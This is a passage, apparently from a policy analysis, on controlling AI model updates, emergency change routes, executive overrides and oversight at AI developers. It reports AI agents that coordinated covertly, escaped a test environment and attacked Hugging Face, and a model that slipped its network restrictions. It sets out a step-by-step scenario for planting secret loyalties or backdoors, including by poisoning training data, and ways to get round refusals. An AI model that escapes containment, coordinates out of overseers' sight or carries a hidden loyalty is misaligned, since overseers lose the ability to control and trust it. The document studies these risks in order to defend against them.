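Developers also have to wait long enough between stages for a fault to show. If a fault takes 20 minutes to appear and the next stage starts after ten, the update reaches more servers before anyone can see the fault. In December 2024 OpenAI had one of the longest outages in its history after it installed a new program to collect measurements from its servers. The program overloaded the software that manages those servers, which other services needed to find one another. But the servers had stored recent addresses and kept working for a while, so the rollout continued before staff understood the extent of the damage,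 as Webtekno's *OpenAI Tarihindeki En Büyük Kesintinin Nedenini Açıkladı* recounts.

Rollback needs preparation too. The developer needs a working copy of the old version and enough machines to run it. Staff should practise the switch, because an untried rollback is itself an untested change. It also helps to release security patches separately. If a patch goes out with a new personality that users hate, rolling back the release reopens the security hole.

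### OpenAI's reviews from training to release

By November 2026 OpenAI was reviewing its most capable models well before any user saw them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three stages for a model, which are research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI staff train and test the model in sandboxes, sealed computing environments with no live internet access. The company assumes it can't yet rely on the model to behave at this stage, so it depends on containment and monitoring. If a monitor detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes.

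At the internal stage, employees use the model for real work. It may have access to the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains. This raises the risk, and the company relies more on the model's good behaviour, while monitors check for data leaks and attempts to get round restrictions. The review before this stage may matter more for catching secret changes than the one before public release, because a model with access to the company's code can influence later updates.

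The external stage is release to customers. OpenAI says its decisions "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and that a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. That wording does not specify which decisions the group must see. The stages are designed around new models. A developer needs a separate, faster route for edits to the system prompt or a filter threshold, which can change what users see as much as a new model can.

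OpenAI set these rules after two security incidents. In July 2026, its models escaped a test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. On September 20, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. A week after the September escape, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that training of such models should not continue without structured safety documentation. It called full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only one type of training, reinforcement learning, and do not cover deployment.

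OpenAI has since introduced Control Room, a central system that can cut off a research job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an order. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), the service that answers users has separate systems for taking a model down. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, OpenAI hasn't published how often it has used Control Room or how many of the alarms were false.

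People disagree about whether developers leave enough time for reviews. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in an October 2026 essay that the company rushes from launch to launch, leaving too little room for care. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* also includes the company's reply that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Both could be right if the reviews are improving, but more slowly than the models.

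### The urgent route

Suppose someone posts a phrase at three in the morning that makes a chatbot give working instructions for a weapon. A fix would take days to go through the normal release process, so the engineer on duty needs emergency access to bypass the approval rule. If the company hasn't set up that access in advance, the engineer will probably find another way around the rule, perhaps by using a colleague's password.

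Emergency rules should be stricter for adding a new fix than for switching off a feature or going back to an approved version. Switching off a feature or going back can annoy users, but it rarely gives an attacker anything new, so one person on duty should be able to do it. The older version must still be on the approved list, or someone could use the emergency route to bring back an old security flaw. A new fix is riskier because nobody has run it before and a dishonest insider could disguise a harmful change as one.

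One reasonable set of rules would be:

| | Ordinary update | Emergency return to an approved version | Emergency fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can start it | The author | Anyone on duty | A named duty officer, who isn't the fix's author |
| Second person's approval | Before release | Within an hour afterwards | Before release |
| Tests | The full set | None | The weakness itself and a short set of normal requests |
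| Staged release | Days | None | At least ten minutes at 1% |
| Signature and log | Required | Required | Required |
| Review afterwards | A sample | Every case | Every case, within two working days |

The duty officer needs a deputy, and both need a clear instruction about what to do when they aren't sure. OpenAI set a rule of this kind in August 2026 for serious alerts from its monitoring. Staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In the September escape, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The job should then have stopped automatically but didn't. People were confused about whether to stop it, and someone finally did so by hand two and a half hours later, as Diario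 TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports. A switch that stops a job in 35 seconds would have saved very little of that time, because people spent nearly all of it deciding whether to stop the job.

Anyone should be able to report a possible emergency. OpenAI's incident plan accepts reports from automated monitors, employees and users, and its response teams then work out the cause and contain the damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Only a few people should be able to declare an emergency, because the declaration unlocks emergency access.

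Like other temporary access, emergency access should expire automatically, say after four hours, and any extension should require a new declaration. The fix should also have to pass the full tests within a set time, perhaps three days. If it misses that deadline, the system should alert senior staff rather than remove the fix, because removing it would reopen the vulnerability.

The access also has to work when other systems are broken. In the December 2024 outage, OpenAI's engineers spotted the problem a few minutes before customers were affected but couldn't fix it quickly, because the fix had to go through the same servers that the fault had overloaded. The company promised a way for engineers to reach those servers under any circumstances. Because such a route is a permanent extra way in, it needs a locked-away credential and an alarm whenever anyone uses it. It also needs a practice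 run a few times a year.

The reviewer should have taken no part in the emergency and should not report to the person who declared it. They compare the log with the stated reason and check that the change did only what it was supposed to do. They also ask whether the emergency was real, since a busy team can mistake impatience about ordinary bugs for an emergency. Before the malicious October release, for example, LiteLLM had relaxed its release rule to speed up bug fixes.

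### Delay against a bad fix

More testing makes a bad fix less likely but leaves the weakness open for longer. Extra testing is worth it for up to

hours = (fall in the chance of a bad fix × cost of a bad fix) ÷ cost of each hour's delay

Suppose that more tests would cut the chance of a bad fix from 5% to 1%, that a bad fix would cost $10 million, and that attackers do $50,000 of damage an hour. The tests would save $400,000 on average, so they justify up to eight hours of delay. If details of the weakness leak and the damage rises to $500,000 an hour, the tests justify only 48 minutes. Nobody knows these numbers during a real emergency, but this calculation shows that a leak should change the plan and that very damaging kinds of failure are worth testing for even in a hurry.

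The October 2026 emergency in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, shows how a leak does that. Researchers at the security company Calif found two flaws in August with help from an AI model. The flaws could let an attacker take over a server without a password. The PHP project prepared a fix and gave it in advance to the organisations that distribute PHP, on condition that they kept quiet until 14:00 UTC on October 22. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) summarises the PHP Foundation's account of what happened next:

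- At about 15:00 on October 20, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread on forums and social media, with no technical details but with false rumours about the timing and severity.
- At 19:30 the project published a notice and moved the release forward by a day.
- At about 20:00 Calif accidentally published a video of a working attack. It deleted the video, but copies circulated.
- At 07:41 on October 21, the security company Chainguard released its version of the fix, more than six hours before the new agreed time.

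Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the fixed program with the old one, so Chainguard's release gave them information about it while most users still had no fix. Chainguard's chief executive defended the decision, saying he had consulted several other researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not just customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. One of the people who first spread the reference numbers apologised. His contact had told him there was no embargo, and had heard the same from her own contact. An embargo depends on everyone who receives the information also being told the conditions, which becomes less likely each time the information is passed on.

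Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider taking offline anything they couldn't fix at once, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline as a precaution, as did the Australian government's cybersecurity site, which carried the official advice on what to do.

ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that three weeks later there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose owners had left the administration page open to the internet. Some experts concluded that people had overestimated the threat, since the attack was much harder to carry out against a real site than in a demonstration. They may be right, but the rush to patch and disconnect could also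 partly explain the low number of break-ins.

The case is also recent evidence of how fast attackers turn a published patch into an attack. Security companies saw attempts within hours of the release. According to Hacktron's *PHP2Shell*, Amazon's cloud business had recorded an attempt against its decoy servers on October 17, four days before the fix and three before the leak, but couldn't say whether it would have worked on a real server. This single case doesn't establish a typical time, especially since a leaked video and an early release gave attackers a head start. But it suggests that a company that waits until the weekend to install a critical patch may be too late to block the first attempts.

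PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years, but fear of breaking other people's extensions slowed them as they debated how to fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. They didn't at first think it was dangerous. PHP's foundation has one full-time employee, and nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions too old to get normal fixes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

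A developer that hosts its own AI model can fix a weakness everywhere before announcing it, and attackers have no patched file to study. It loses much of this advantage when the model runs on other companies' clouds, and all of it when people have downloaded the weights. A jailbreak can also spread as a single sentence, without anyone having to study a patch. A safety filter can serve as a quick first fix for jailbreaks while staff work on a better one. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, did something similar for PHP by blocking the known forms of attack for all its customers, including non-paying ones.

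The best-known faulty update of recent years was an accident. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Falcon, its protection software for businesses, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost the use of their systems. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but a crashed computer couldn't download the correction, so in many cases someone had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand. It took about ten days to get 99% of the computers working again.

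The update was a small data file that described new attack techniques to look for. CrowdStrike's later analysis found that the file relied on 21 values, while the program reading it supplied only 20. In every test and in months of normal use, files had accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the program never tried to read the missing one. The new file was the first to need that value, and a separate checking program failed to reject it because of another fault.

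A staged release would have caught the faulty file within minutes, because the computers crashed almost at once. Had CrowdStrike first sent the file to 1% of those computers and waited ten minutes, at most about 85,000 would have crashed. The company already released new versions of the program itself in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent data files to everyone immediately because they were meant for responding quickly to new attacks. After the crashes, it began releasing those files in stages, gave customers more control over when they arrive, corrected the program that checks them, and hired outside firms to review its code.

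CrowdStrike had in effect made an emergency route its normal route for one type of change. AI developers could easily do the same with system prompts and filter settings, which also look like small bits of text or data and often need changing in a hurry. A manager can check for this by counting how many of last month's changes skipped a stage and how many of those were real emergencies.

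## Limiting executives who can overrule the process

A chief executive can get around two-person approval without stealing a password, by telling two engineers that a change is urgent, granting an exception, or moving a stubborn reviewer to another team. Whether anyone can stop them depends on who can approve releases and who appoints those people.

### Who decides on a major release

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, recommends safeguards for powerful new models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, top management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI still described roles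 for both the group and the committee.

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the board and trust have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic with other companies, such as by arguing that rivals' models already create most of the danger.

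Google DeepMind and xAI were vaguer in their 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind left approval to corporate bodies such as its AGI Safety Council. xAI promised to make someone responsible for each main danger but didn't set up an independent body that could block a release.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Staff experts | Safety staff | Not specified |
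| Who decides | Top management | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Corporate bodies such as the AGI Safety Council | Management |
| Who can delay or reverse | The board's safety committee | The board, and in some cases the trust | Google's management | Management |
| Who has power over the top managers | Directors whom OpenAI's nonprofit appoints | Directors, most of whom the trust elects | Alphabet's board, where two founders hold about half the shareholder votes | The board of SpaceX, which owns xAI |

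According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's recent stock-market listing concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands. The last column of the table therefore leads back to him.

OpenAI's committee has the best record of using its power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was a member when the company set it up in May 2024. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes how it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter that September. Kolter has since testified in court that the committee twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data delayed other models, and that nobody pushed back.

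The testimony appears in a report by Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring. The coalition also found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has any staff. Everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sits on the board of the company the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. Two recently appointed directors run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. OpenAI hasn't published what counts as a "safety and security" decision, so outsiders can't tell which changes the committee could stop.

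Anthropic's trust has a different limit. It can elect and remove directors but can't dismiss the chief executive without a majority of the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven. The trust elects three directors, and other shareholders, among whom the co-founders hold a majority of the votes, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but that director can't be appointed or removed without the consent of a nominating committee that the founders are likely to control. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company is putting its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on that committee. If these accounts are right, the trust could replace three directors and still be one vote short of the majority needed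 to dismiss the chief executive.

### What the release rules leave out

These rules are mostly about new models with dangerous abilities. METR's 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists nine developers whose policies set capability thresholds, including all four in the table. A model crosses a threshold when it can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Rewriting a system prompt doesn't usually make a model more capable, so it doesn't usually cross a threshold.

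OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers risks of severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. Under the framework, OpenAI "may" run a lighter set of tests when it releases an updated model, and it doesn't have to revise its report on the model if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it.

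Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that its top safety body will approve every edit to a system prompt, filter threshold or routing rule. The rules cover some of these changes indirectly. For example, Anthropic promises either to keep the safeguards described in its latest risk report or to report noteworthy changes, so a much weaker filter should appear in a later report, though possibly months after users got it. An instruction that slanted the model's answers about a politician might never appear in one. For most routine changes, the only protection is ordinary engineering approval, a process that managers can change without telling the public.

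Leaders also have a say in changing the release rules. At OpenAI, several senior officers can propose a change to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department runs the process, and the company publishes important changes within 30 days of making them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes them by the day they take effect. Anthropic's arrangement is stricter, but the company issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The commentator thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the document is really a plan, because Anthropic can rewrite it at any time, and that readers have to trust the company. That seems fair, although a published plan at least lets people notice when the company departs from it.

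### Leaders as insiders

Security staff usually look for insider threats by watching for conduct that doesn't fit a person's job. This works badly for executives, because almost any conduct can fit their jobs. If a junior engineer asks at midnight for the training data of an unreleased model, someone will probably ask why, but the same request from the chief executive looks like diligence. This is one reason Banerjee and Aarne single out executives.

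An executive can influence a review without giving an improper order, because reviewers work for the people who want the release. They know who decides their pay, their computing budget and whether their team will exist next year. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

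OpenAI's published measures against insider threats consist of screening, training and monitoring employees and contractors, sandboxing models, and requiring multi-party approval for unreleased weights. It describes no separate measures for its leaders. Anthropic has recommended such measures for the industry but hasn't committed to adopting them on its own.

### What a secret loyalty would gain its owner

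Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case for worrying about leaders. Rulers and executives have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse, resign or talk. A leader who replaces them with obedient AI systems no longer faces that risk.

In their central scenario, the steps are:

1. A company replaces many of its researchers with AI systems that follow instructions as long as these are legal. Some engineers want stricter ethical limits, but managers argue that the limits would slow down the work.
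2. The chief executive privately tells these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. No human has to know.
3. That generation helps to build later ones and passes on the loyalty.
4. Governments and armed forces adopt the later models, which behave normally and pass their tests.
5. When the chief executive needs them, the models act for him, in the extreme case by helping to stage a coup.

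Bribing an official gains a plotter one helper, but planting a loyalty to themselves in a widely used model would give them one in every office that uses it, with no need to keep paying them. The model could also be used for much less dramatic things than a coup, such as withholding damaging information about that person or recommending their company for contracts.

Banerjee and Aarne rank such attacks by sophistication. They consider a general political slant the least worrying, because standard tests can find it fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because the model misbehaves only when it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase. A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, but it would have to work out for itself what would help its owner, recognise when someone is testing it, and keep up the deception across many tasks.

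### How well the argument stands up

The coup scenario depends on AI that is better than top human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought stresses that no such system existed in April 2025. Banerjee and Aarne, writing later, still thought models lacked the awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme on someone's behalf. More recently, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" as low.

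This objection became somewhat weaker in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages through a channel they had improvised, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. So groups of models can already coordinate on a long task without their developer noticing. But these agents weren't serving a person, and they didn't have to appear loyal to everyone else for years.

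The simpler attacks don't need such capable models. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. A backdoor that switches off a model's refusals would be useful to an executive today, even if the model couldn't identify whom it was serving.

Another objection is that too many people would have to keep quiet. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that planting a loyalty takes 20 people who understand what they are doing, and that each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, which ought to deter most executives. With five people, it rises to about 59%. If one executive can do the work with AI agents, there are no accomplices who could report it. The objection is therefore strong while people still do most of a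 company's work, and it gets weaker as the company automates its research.

A company's owners are entitled to decide what their product is like, just as a newspaper's owner can choose its politics, and a chatbot has to have some character. A secret loyalty is different because users, customers and often the company's own directors don't know about it, so they can't object or go elsewhere. The difference is less clear in practice, because an owner can make a change openly without explaining whose interests it serves.

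### Elon Musk and Grok

Musk's influence on xAI's chatbot Grok is the best-known case of an owner openly steering a model, because Musk often complained about its answers in public. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadlier than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail", said Grok was repeating the traditional media, and said he was working on it. Soon afterwards he announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" and then to retrain Grok on the result.

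In early July, xAI used its published system prompt to instruct Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and to assume that media viewpoints were biased. xAI removed the first instruction on July 8, the day of Grok's antisemitic posts. Two days later, Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead, which Musk has worried about for years.

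The New York Times, which reported this exchange in September 2025, also asked Grok 41 political questions under successive versions of the published prompt. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, mainly on government and the economy, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. A single order to make Grok more conservative would not obviously produce that mixture.

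The posts, the prompts and the changed answers are documented, but the claim that Musk ordered particular lines is inferred from his posts and the timing. That inference is strong for the answer he promised to fix overnight and much weaker for Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions. According to xAI, the model could identify xAI as its developer and so searched for what the company or Musk had said. If this is right, a model can favour its owner without anyone deliberately making it do so, which makes an auditor's job harder.

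xAI's stated aim is for Grok to seek the truth, and Musk has said that it should be politically neutral. After the Grok 4 episode the company told the model not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI. Of the unauthorised February edit that protected Musk from criticism, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved at any point.

Musk announced his displeasure to millions of people, and anyone could read the prompts, so none of this shows a secret loyalty. But two-person approval would not have prevented the changes, since the owner can normally get a second approval by asking for one. If xAI had made the same changes by retraining the model, outsiders could have measured the new answers but would have had no instruction to read.

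### No executive alone

The simplest remedy is to give executives no push access. They rarely need it, and if a chief executive has to ask an engineer to make a change, there is at least one witness. Forethought wants developers' security to hold up against senior executives, which also means that executives can't administer the approval tool or hold enough shares of a signing key to use it alone.

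An executive could still get around a two-person approval rule with two obedient engineers, or with one engineer and an AI agent that the system counts as a reviewer. This is harder if the second approver for an executive's request works in a different part of the company and the request goes automatically to a board member. The company will also need a rule for a founder who writes code. The simplest is to treat the founder like any other engineer and have someone outside their team review the code.

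### Published rules of behaviour

If a company publishes rules for how its model should behave, employees and outsiders can compare an instruction with them. OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, in October 2026. NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that the new version starts from faithfulness to what users, developers and OpenAI intend. A rule like this has to specify who speaks for the company when its chief executive's wishes conflict with its published policy.

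OpenAI also said that its current models don't yet fully follow the new rules. This is honest, and probably true of every developer, but it could let a dishonest insider pass off a planted behaviour as an ordinary training failure. Checking the training itself would help more. Anthropic's planned AI search of its development logs is also meant to find training data and processes that conflict with its published constitution for Claude.

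An executive who controls the text of published rules can make them too vague to be effective, but the new wording will be on the public record. An executive who controls training can simply ignore the rules until someone looks at the training data.

### Consent from a board or outsiders

A board can't approve every edit to a prompt, but it could insist on approving a few kinds of change. These might include changes to the approval rule itself, the removal of monitoring, and instructions that treat the company's owners, rivals or favoured politicians differently from other people. Emergency fixes could take effect first and go to the board within a day or two.

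A board's formal power over a chief executive can fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman after he allegedly misled them. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and he returned within days. An investigation later found that his conduct had not required his removal, but it reportedly gave employees no confidential way to share what they knew. A popular chief executive can therefore defeat a board through the staff. A less popular one can do so by helping to choose the directors or controlling what they hear. Outsiders still don't know whether OpenAI's safety committee heard about the earlier warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face.

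Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to taking power. It replies that a leader can't single-handedly abolish government oversight, that good safeguards are awkward to remove once people rely on them, and that some leaders will never develop the ambition to take power if they never see an easy opportunity. The last point is speculative, but it is a good reason to set up safeguards early, while the leaders who must agree to them have no plans that the safeguards would obstruct.

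Outsiders can also give or refuse consent after testing a model. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has engaged Apollo Research to study whether its models could "covertly work against their developers' intentions". Such a study would also need to treat a model's loyalty to one of the developer's executives as a violation, even though a developer in some sense intended it.

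### Protection for staff who report

Employees are the most likely to notice an improper order, so a company should make it safe for them to report one. Anthropic promises its staff an anonymous way to report breaches of its safety policy, a choice of who receives the report, and protection from retaliation. It also promises to update the board every quarter on all such reports, proven or not. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, which seems an odd gap. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety concerns.

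California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, bars developers from punishing certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities or inside the company. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The protection covers only catastrophic risks and breaches of the act, so it may not extend to an engineer who reports an instruction telling the AI to flatter the company's owner.

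Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. The researchers say they had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

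OpenAI denies that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. It says an investigation found clear violations of its rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, but a company that wanted to punish critics would give the same explanation.

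The researchers' other claim, that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. In the earlier example, if fear cuts each person's chance of reporting from 10% to 3%, the chance that all 20 stay silent rises from 12% to 54%. Before anyone who works on safety or has recently filed a report is dismissed, someone outside management, such as a director with their own lawyer, could review the decision. Executives could still get round this by making the person's job unpleasant until they resign.

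### When splitting knowledge helps the person at the top

Companies split secret work among teams so that a spy or a careless employee can reveal only part of it. This is a sensible defence against junior insiders, but it also makes it harder for honest employees to recognise a plot. Suppose an executive wants to plant a secret loyalty in a model. One team prepares some unusual training examples, which it believes are for a security test. Another trains the model on a dataset whose hash matches the approved one. A third runs the standard evaluations, which don't include a test for secret loyalties. Each team does its job properly, and only the executive knows that their combined work gives the model a secret loyalty.

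If only four of the 20 people in the example see enough to understand the plan, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, compared with 12% when all 20 understand it. The executive usually decides who needs to know what, and can call curiosity a security breach. OpenAI's critics fear something like this, though stricter rules on sensitive information are also a reasonable response to theft.

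Forethought recommends that developers share information about their models' capabilities, rules and use of computing power, and give several independent groups access to the strongest models. A company can do part of this without full public disclosure by letting a small audit team read, but not change, all the training data, logs and approvals, and report to the board. That access would make the team an attractive target for spies. An executive could also defeat the team by choosing its members or by keeping a project off the logged systems. To detect unlogged projects, the team needs to compare the logs with something the executive can't easily hide, such as the total computing power the company paid for.

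### Models that refuse to help

As AI takes over more of the research, models may have to refuse some of the requests that employees refuse now. Forethought recommends training research models to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or bypass security. A rule to obey the law isn't enough, because planting a secret loyalty in a company's own product may not clearly be illegal. In its published constitution, Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

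Executives can get around a model's refusal to plant a loyalty by using a research version without the usual safeguards, retraining the model until it complies, or switching to another company's downloadable weights. They can also divide the work into harmless-looking requests, just as they could split it among human teams. Some requests to plant a loyalty are legitimate, since researchers such as Lamerton and Roger have to build disloyal models to learn how to detect them. A model that always refused would obstruct that research, but if it helped whenever it was told "this is for a test", a chief executive could get its help by saying the same thing.

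A company could handle the legitimate cases by having someone outside the project approve each experiment in advance and by keeping the resulting models off the live servers. It could also record every refusal in a log that executives can't edit, so that someone who keeps rewording the same request adds an entry with each attempt.

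## What customers and governments can refuse, demand or order

A business that builds on an AI model can't see who approved the latest update, but it can sometimes refuse it. Governments can do the same when they are customers, and can also order a developer to change a product or switch it off.

### How long a customer can keep an old version

Businesses that use a model through its developer's API can usually stay on one version by requesting it by its exact name. A request for OpenAI's "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" goes to the weights from that date, while a request for "gpt-4o" goes to whichever version OpenAI has set as the default.

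People who use the ChatGPT or Claude apps can at most choose among the models the developer offers. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. After users protested, it brought the old model back for paying users within days, then removed it again in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice.

API customers get longer, and so do customers of Microsoft and Amazon, which offer other companies' models on their clouds. The table gives terms that the four companies published in 2025 and early 2026, though they revise their terms often.

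| Where the customer buys | Notice before a version retires | On the retirement date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests for that version fail |
| OpenAI's API | Varies; the preview of GPT-4.5 got three months | Requests fail |
| Microsoft's Azure, for OpenAI's models | At least 60 days for generally available models | Depending on the customer's settings, a newer version takes over or requests fail |
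| Amazon Bedrock | At least six months, with no retirement in the first year | Requests fail |

On those terms, a customer who wants time to prepare may do better buying Claude from Amazon than from Anthropic. Microsoft's customers have to choose in advance whether to allow automatic upgrades. If they don't, an application that nobody has maintained stops working on the model's retirement date, and if they do, it keeps working but with a new model that the customer may not have tested.

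In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models, including retired ones, for as long as the company lasts. It didn't promise to keep retired models available to customers.

A customer who fixes a model version fixes only its weights. In August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's serving systems made Claude's answers worse for some customers, although the model hadn't changed. In the worst hour, one of the bugs sent 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer documents. A developer can also retrain a safety filter without changing the version name, or reroute flagged requests to an older model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. The notice periods in the table apply to retirement, so a customer may learn about a new filter only when some of its requests start failing. A government order can override any of these notice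 periods, as Fable 5's customers found on June 12.

### Copies that a cloud company or government runs

When a customer has its own copy, someone other than the developer installs the new version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this works at the Pentagon:

1. Anthropic supplies a complete new model, because it can't patch an installed Claude model the way programmers patch ordinary software.
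2. The cloud providers and the department test its security and run their own evaluations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare the answers with earlier baselines and with what people would say.
3. Anthropic answers questions and responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.
4. The model goes into operational use only after approval.

This account comes from Anthropic's own witness, but the government didn't rebut it and relied on the part about testing in its own arguments.

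According to the same order, Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore can't simply switch on a new filter there, though that is often the quickest way to fix a jailbreak. Agencies that use the ordinary commercial Claude get its ordinary safeguards, which can cause other problems. In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to resolve the issue.

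A developer can decide who gets a running copy of its model even when it has no access to that copy. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that by the start of December 2026, Amazon's government cloud was offering Claude Mythos 5.2 to US public-sector security teams, but only to those that had passed Anthropic's verification programme.

The right to refuse updates also doesn't include the right to make them. *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, in Business Law Today, argues that the Pentagon needs AI systems it can have modified and upgraded when necessary, and that its strategy for acquiring the legal rights to do this is conflicted. Without those rights, a customer that falls out with its supplier can keep running the old model but can't improve it.

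### What refusing an update costs

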